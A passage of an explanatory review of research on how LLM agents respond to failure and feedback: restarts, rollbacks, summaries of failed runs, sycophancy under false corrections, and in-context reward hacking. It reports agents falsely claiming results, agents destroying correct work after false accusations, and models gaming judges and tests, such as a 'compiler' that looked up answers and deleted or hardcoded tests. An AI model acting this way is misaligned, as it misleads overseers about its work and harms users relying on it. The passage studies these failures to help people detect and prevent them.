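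Converting Wang and colleagues' percentages into numbers of runs shows where the gain came from. The monitor stopped 194 of Qwen3.6-27B's 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

| Outcome after the restart | Cold restart | With the old edits on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rescued, of 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Successes lost, of 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain | 1 | 26 |

Keeping the old edits rescued 10 more failing runs and saved 15 more of the runs that the monitor should have left alone. Many of those agents were probably close to a working repair when the monitor interrupted them, so the new run could continue from their edits. The procedure also lets an agent finish the edits it has begun before the restart. Without that delay, the restart lost 15 successes instead of 7.

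So the old edits helped largely by preserving work when a run was wrongly judged to have failed. They would matter less to someone who is sure that a run has failed, and a cold restart would look better than it does here. Restarts with the old edits also raised Qwen3.6-27B's total token use by 44%, compared with 18% for cold restarts.

Wang and colleagues gave the new run edits rather than a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries led it back to the old run's faulty reasoning. They give no figures for this.

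### Rolling back part of a run

A rollback keeps the useful beginning of a run, provided someone can tell where the useful part ends. In Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, a second copy of the agent's model does this. The method, GA-Rollback, works as follows:

1. After each action, the assistant reads the run and looks for a mistake. If it finds one, it names the action and explains what was wrong.
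2. The program estimates the assistant's confidence from the average probability of the words it wrote, and discards the feedback if this is below 0.93.
3. Otherwise the program resets the environment, replays the actions that came before the mistake, and gives the agent the explanation. It allows up to six rollbacks per task.

On household tasks, the assistant also stays silent for the first six actions, since exploring a room can look like a series of mistakes.

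Li and colleagues tested three small models on ALFWorld, WebShop and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. They compared rollback with Reflexion, which restarts the task with a written reflection on the failed attempt. The table gives success rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | No correction | Rollback | Restart with a reflection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
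| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 25.7% | 27.6% | 30.0% |
| GLM-4 9B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 39.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.2% | 48.8% | 50.1% | 53.8% |

Rollback and restarting scored within two points of each other for every model. Combining them did best on average, which suggests that they repair somewhat different failures, although the combination also gives the agent more chances. The comparison may favor restarting, because Reflexion normally relies on a signal that the first attempt failed, while the rollback assistant has to judge that itself.

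On the Game of 24, rollback used three to four times as many tokens as the agent without correction. The assistant also needed the waiting period to help much. With Qwen2.5 14B on ALFWorld, success was 88.1% with the wait, 80.6% without it and 78.3% with no assistant, so an assistant that interrupted the exploration added only 2.3 percentage points.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how far back to restart an agent after it fails. They took desktop tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and restarted it either from the beginning or from one of three restored points partway through: the step before the first error, a step chosen by a language model, or a randomly chosen earlier step. Resuming from any of these points beat starting over, though the gap shrank as the agent was given more retries. Since even a random step did better than the beginning, the benefit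 can't depend entirely on finding the exact error.

In that experiment the researchers restored the computer's state perfectly. Outside a laboratory, the agent often has to undo its actions through the same menus and buttons it used to take them. Bang and colleagues tested this by leading agents off course in tasks they could do, letting them try to return to the earlier state, and then replaying the rest of a successful run. If the replay failed to complete the task, the state had not been fully restored, even if the screen looked right. Agents almost never restored the earlier state unprompted. When a separate procedure prompted them to restore it and described the target state, their success rate rose more than tenfold. Poor attempts at recovery could leave the run worse off than before.

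### An account of the failed attempt

The fourth response depends on what the new run receives. In *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the record of a run into a structured account for the next one. The model groups the agent's actions into subtasks and condenses repeated attempts at the same thing into one entry, which keeps the failed approaches, the one that worked, and the output that proves it worked. It then checks whether later steps solved earlier problems. The account summarizes finished subtasks briefly and gives the details of unfinished ones.

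In one example, an agent had to read a table of sales, write the total to one file and draw a chart in another. It wrote the total after two failed attempts but never produced the chart, because three plotting tools were missing. The account for the new run describes how to recreate the first file and which tools not to try for the second.

The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran every task a second time, whether or not the first run had succeeded. A plain repeat should therefore score about the same as the first attempt, and any task that succeeded the first time but failed the second counts against the method. The model writing the accounts was not given the first run's score.

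| What the second run received | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt) | 44.6% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| Advice written from the task alone | 41.2% | 53.9% | 69.3% | 43.8% |
| The raw record of the first run | 38.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| The DENSE account | 52.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 50.9% |
| The raw record and the hidden tests' output | 44.9% | 66.7% | 83.9% | 53.9% |

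All four agents did better with the DENSE account than with the raw record, by 3.4 to 13.9 points. MiniMax did worse with the raw record than with no record, and only the DENSE account clearly helped it. MiniMax and DeepSeek also did better with the DENSE account than with the raw record combined with oracle feedback from the tests. The way a new run receives the old run's history can evidently matter as much as whether it learns what went wrong.

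The result is also evidence against simple overload as an explanation. An account could be as long as 180 kilobytes, the length of a short book, but the second runs that received one still used 19% to 44% fewer tokens than the first runs.

Agents may get much of the benefit without the elaborate structure. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a single summary of the whole run, covering what was complete, what had been learned and what to do next, GPT-5.5 scored 72.7%. The improvement over the first attempt was more than half of the full method's, but the score was not meaningfully better than with the raw record.

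If these accounts led to the trap that Wang and colleagues noticed with summaries, they did not do so often enough to outweigh the gains. One difference is that a DENSE account ties each claim to something the agent observed, so a new run starts with a finding, such as a missing tool, rather than a theory about why the task is hard. Nobody has yet tested whether this difference explains the result.

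### What developers advise

The makers of coding tools give advice that mostly agrees with these results, though none of it comes with measurements. Visual Studio Code's *Get an agent back on track*, a guide for users of that editor, matches the response to the symptom:

- If the agent is working safely but in the wrong direction, send a correction.
- If it is about to do something destructive, stop it at once and ask what it has already done.
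- If an ambiguous request caused the trouble, edit the request and resend it. The editor then reverts the file changes made since.
- If changes after a known point are unwanted, restore the checkpoint that the editor saved there.
- If the conversation is full of conflicting instructions, start a new one and supply the decisions made so far, the current state of the work and the way to check it.

The guide warns that neither a correction nor a checkpoint reverses terminal commands, deployments or changes to outside services. When an agent repeats a failure, the guide advises against messages such as "try again" and recommends asking the agent which assumption the error disproves and what it could do other than repeat the failed action. This advice makes sense given how small agents behave after a call fails, but it leaves the failed calls in the context.

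In *How I Learned to Stop Course-Correcting and Start Using Message Checkpoints*, the coding-agent company Cline recommends going back to the message where the conversation went wrong, rewriting it and restoring everything to that point. The article also reports that engineers at Anthropic advise Claude Code users to save their state, let the agent run, and start again if the result is poor instead of arguing with the agent.

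As evidence, Cline cites Laban and colleagues' experiments with requirements spread over several turns. These experiments support rewriting a request that left something out, but they give little reason to abandon a run whose request was fine. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, starting again with no new information gained Qwen3.6-27B one run out of 500.

The remaining difficulty is knowing when to give up. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that agents also make errors in successful runs, but that these runs differ from failed ones because the agent recovers. It recommends that an agent stop editing and question its diagnosis once a repair has gone on much longer than successful repairs usually take. The agent's own progress reports are unreliable for deciding when to stop, because in 26% of the failed runs the agent claimed results it had not achieved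 and gave false evidence for them.

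## When the feedback is wrong or measures the wrong thing

An agent can also respond to feedback too readily. If the feedback is false, the agent may abandon correct work to follow it. If the feedback is a score that measures the wrong thing, the agent may raise the score without improving the work, and each further round gives it another chance to do so.

### Giving up a right answer

In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often a model abandons an answer when a user merely questions it. Each conversation went as follows:

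1. A simulated user asks a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model picks one.
2. The user challenges the answer, whether or not it is right, with one of five messages. Some only ask "Are you sure?", and others claim the support of a teacher or a PhD.
3. The model replies, and a program compares its final answer with its first.

In 67,640 conversations, ten models answered questions from seven sets and then received a challenge such as "Are you sure?" They changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. The drop was 6.4 points for GPT-4 and 35.1 for Claude 1.3. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points after "Are you sure?" and by 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?", though neither message contains any information about the question. Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the changes weren't random. Accuracy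 still fell because the models began with more right answers than wrong ones, and a changed wrong answer could become a different wrong answer.

Current models are much steadier when feedback is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a correct student solution to a problem about forces in a structure and a question in which the student insisted the solution was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. On problems they had solved themselves, the proprietary models together still rejected 12.4% of the correct solutions. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the fewest, 1.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most, 25.5%.

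### False accusations and faulty tools

An agent that believes a false criticism can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on the criticism. For *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent has completed or inherited correct work, then reads a message or file that blames this work for a later problem. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the fact that would settle the dispute is elsewhere, for instance on another company's dashboard. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

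Fourteen models running in Claude Code damaged correct work at rates ranging from 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7). Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The stronger models commonly acknowledged evidence that the work was correct before damaging it. Claude Opus 5 had first cited such evidence in about 59% of the runs where it did damage.

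False information can also come from a tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's prompt and loop the same and changed only what its searches returned. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely its answers to HotPotQA questions matched the correct ones.

| Search results | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| None | 22.3 | 52.7 |
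| Misleading every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Misleading search results were far worse than none. But Qwen scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading, so it could often recover from an isolated error. A warning that tools might be unreliable helped only a little. A filter that caught nearly all of the false results also helped only a little, because the model then had to rely on its own memory. These are old models, and newer ones may be less likely to accept search results that don't fit the question.

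### Easy to correct or hard to mislead

A model that yields easily to feedback is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. Resistance protects a model from wrong feedback but makes it hard to steer, as with the models that kept choosing options they knew had been rejected. A test that measures only how well a model resists wrong feedback, or only how well it accepts correction, can make a bad model look good. For example, a model that never changed its answer would lose no accuracy in the FlipFlop experiment, even though it would also ignore valid corrections.

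Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both sides. They picked questions that a model consistently answered right and others that it consistently answered wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the first set and the right answer to the second, using the same kinds of message. If *H* is the share of right corrections that the model accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones, its ability to discriminate between them is

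*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). A model that accepts 84% of right corrections and 50% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of about 1. So does a model that accepts 50% and 16%. The second is more stubborn but no better at discriminating.

Two versions of GPT-6 Luna had a *d*′ (a measure of how well a model tells right corrections from wrong ones) of 1.5 to 1.8 and accepted at most 25% of wrong corrections. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted at least 96% of wrong corrections. More forceful wording made little difference. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't consult made five of the seven models more willing to accept corrections and lowered *d*′ for DeepSeek and the three Ministral models.

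Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed authority, Llama's acceptance of wrong corrections fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of right ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna became less likely to accept either kind and was no better at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Ministral 3B's behavior hardly changed.

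The same trade-off appears when agents act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models 24 tasks, such as avoiding fraudulent listings or choosing a safe code change, while another model supplied good or bad advice. They tested two protections. The first was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The second, a "vigilance harness", prompted the model in separate contexts for what it would do unadvised and how good the advised action was, then weighed the two. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with having no adviser, calculated from their averages.

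| Protection | Bad advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning in the prompt | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The harness prevented most of the harm but also removed most of the benefit of good advice, contrary to the abstract's claim that it retains that benefit. On average, an agent with the harness did about as well as one with no adviser.

The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by good advice at 0.54 on average and those recommended by bad advice at −0.47. But the harness's formula made little use of this ability. In a task with only one decision, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would have to rate the advised action at about 0.9 before the harness chose it over the agent's own action.

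### Checking the correction

A good response depends on evidence about the disputed claim, not on how confident or senior the person making it sounds. This is much easier when the agent can get such evidence. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, a customer-service agent could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without confirmation, however hard the user pressed, and they made at least 98% of the confirmed changes. The clear rule and checkable fact worked even for Llama, one of the five, which had yielded to almost every false claim about its answers.

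Mao and colleagues tested a similar rule on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Before undoing finished work, the agent had to present new evidence that it could check in the workspace. The share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. It fell to 11.9% when a program instead blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed the request again. Every accusation in these tests was false, so the tests can't show how often either measure would prevent a justified repair.

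Giving a model room to reason may help too. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models on multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before answering again. Raising the limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens increased the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-8B corrected from 21.8% to 43.1%, while the share of right answers it abandoned stayed at about 13%. Part of this gain is probably unrelated to the challenge, because the model gave its first answer without written reasoning.

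Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to try to stop it from yielding. The share of right answers the model abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Training has had mixed results. The FlipFlop researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions mixed with conversations in which its answer was challenged. In half of those conversations, the right response was to change the answer. This cut the model's loss of accuracy from 9.5 to 3.8 points, though they don't report whether it also accepted more right corrections. With SCoRe, the reinforcement-learning method of Kumar and colleagues, the model repaired more wrong answers and also spoiled fewer right ones. But SCoRe's standard message said only that there might be an error, so this doesn't show that the model would resist a specific false claim.

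*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that ordinary training on people's preferences makes a model more likely to agree with users whenever agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones.

### Scores that rise without better work

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what someone wants, as a reviewer's score stands in for the quality of an essay. Reward hacking means raising the proxy without achieving the goal. It is best known from training, but it can also happen while a model revises its work in response to feedback. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the text in the model's context changes while the model stays the same.

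Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated it with 23 college application essays:

1. A model acting as judge reads an essay, scores it from 1 to 10 using a written rubric, and suggests improvements.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as author and rewrites the essay.
3. The judge scores the new version, and the cycle repeats until the author has rewritten the essay five times.
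4. People with a background in the humanities score the versions using the same rubric. Three people score each version, and nobody sees two versions from the same series.

When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than the human raters did, and the human raters' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising.

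A fresh copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave scores close to people's. So GPT-3.5 being a poor judge of essays can't alone explain the inflated scores. The gap between the model's scores and people's was clear when the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the judge and author to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and people scored its later essays higher than its earlier ones.

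A score can also be accurate but leave something out. Pan and colleagues summarise another 2024 experiment, in which Alexander Pan's team had a model repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, which the loop wasn't designed to control.

Newer systems that improve their own prompts have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one whose judge gave higher scores for certain technical terms. The system rewrote its prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of those terms, and its score went up. Tuning the judge did not reliably fix the problem. The tuned judge agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

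### Passing the visible tests

For coding agents, the proxy is usually a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, but they never saw the held-out tests, which combined those features as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a held-out test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups.

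Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but often failed many of the held-out ones. With Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 points. The gap was larger for larger programs, reaching at most 21 points when the reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines and as much as 100 when it had more than 25,000. Further rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it grew.

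Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap", but it also includes ordinary mistakes. An agent that isn't gaming the tests can still build two features that work separately but fail together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of gaming. The code is better evidence. One agent in *SpecBench* wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other signs, such as code that behaves differently when it detects a test's file name or expected output.

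### When the agent learns only how many tests fail

Suppose that 20 visible tests cover auth.ts and three of them fail. After each round, a program runs the tests, tells the agent only how many failed, and keeps the version with the lowest number. Five held-out tests check the same login behaviour with different inputs. The agent could produce any of these versions:

| Version | Visible tests that fail | Held-out tests that fail |
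|---|---|---|
| Original code | 3 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| Honest but incomplete repair | 1 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| Original code, with the three failing tests deleted | 0 of 17 | 4 of 5 |
| Code that returns the expected answers for the three failing inputs | 0 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| Complete repair | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The program ranks deleting the tests above a repair that fixes most of the problem, and it scores deletion the same as a complete repair. An agent can take such a shortcut without intending to cheat. If each round has an independent 5% chance of producing a shortcut that brings the number of failing tests to zero, the chance that at least one appears within ten rounds is about 40%. Once one appears, the program keeps it unless a complete repair came first.

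Reporting the number of passing tests would expose the deletion, because that number stays at 17, but it wouldn't expose the stored answers. Running the original tests from a copy the agent can't edit would also expose only the deletion. The held-out tests expose both shortcuts and rank the incomplete repair above them. They work best as a final check, because an agent that sees their results after every round could start fitting its code to them too.

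An independent reviewer would see the deleted tests or the stored answers in the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to detect cheating on programming problems where agents could easily cheat. A language model reviewing the solutions was very good at detecting clear cases, and held-out tests added little. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, held-out tests revealed large failures in programs that passed their visible tests. A reviewer can see how the agent passed, while held-out tests show whether the program works on new cases. The essay experiment gives a reason to keep the reviewer's context separate from the agent's.

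### Security flaws over rounds of revision

Tests seldom cover everything that matters, and security is easy to leave out. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of code that had no known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction. The researchers looked for vulnerabilities after every round, but nobody corrected the code before the next one. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample was 2.1 in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities in total, and requests to improve security led to 38. (The abstract reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, which must be measured from an early revision, since the original code had none.)

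In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline when GPT-4o revised code ten times in each of 96 series. 43.7% of the series ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. When they counted only serious vulnerabilities in code by three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller share of series got worse, between 4.2% and 10.5%.

A later experiment tested whether automatic checks between rounds would help GPT-5 Nano. One check rejected any revision in which a scanner found new vulnerabilities of a known type. Another required the revision to pass its tests. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the finished code for weaknesses that the scanner can't recognise, such as the removal of a function that checks user input.

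| Check between rounds | Series with more scanner-detected vulnerabilities | Series with more hidden weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner and tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full method | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner's count looked perfect, but hidden weaknesses did not become less common. Chen and colleagues think that passing the scan led the model to make larger changes, but with 96 series at most, the rise from 12.5% to 20.8% could be due to chance. Their full method also identifies the code's existing defences before each revision and rejects changes that remove them. It was much safer by this measure, but it rejected so many revisions that the model completed only 77% of the requested changes.
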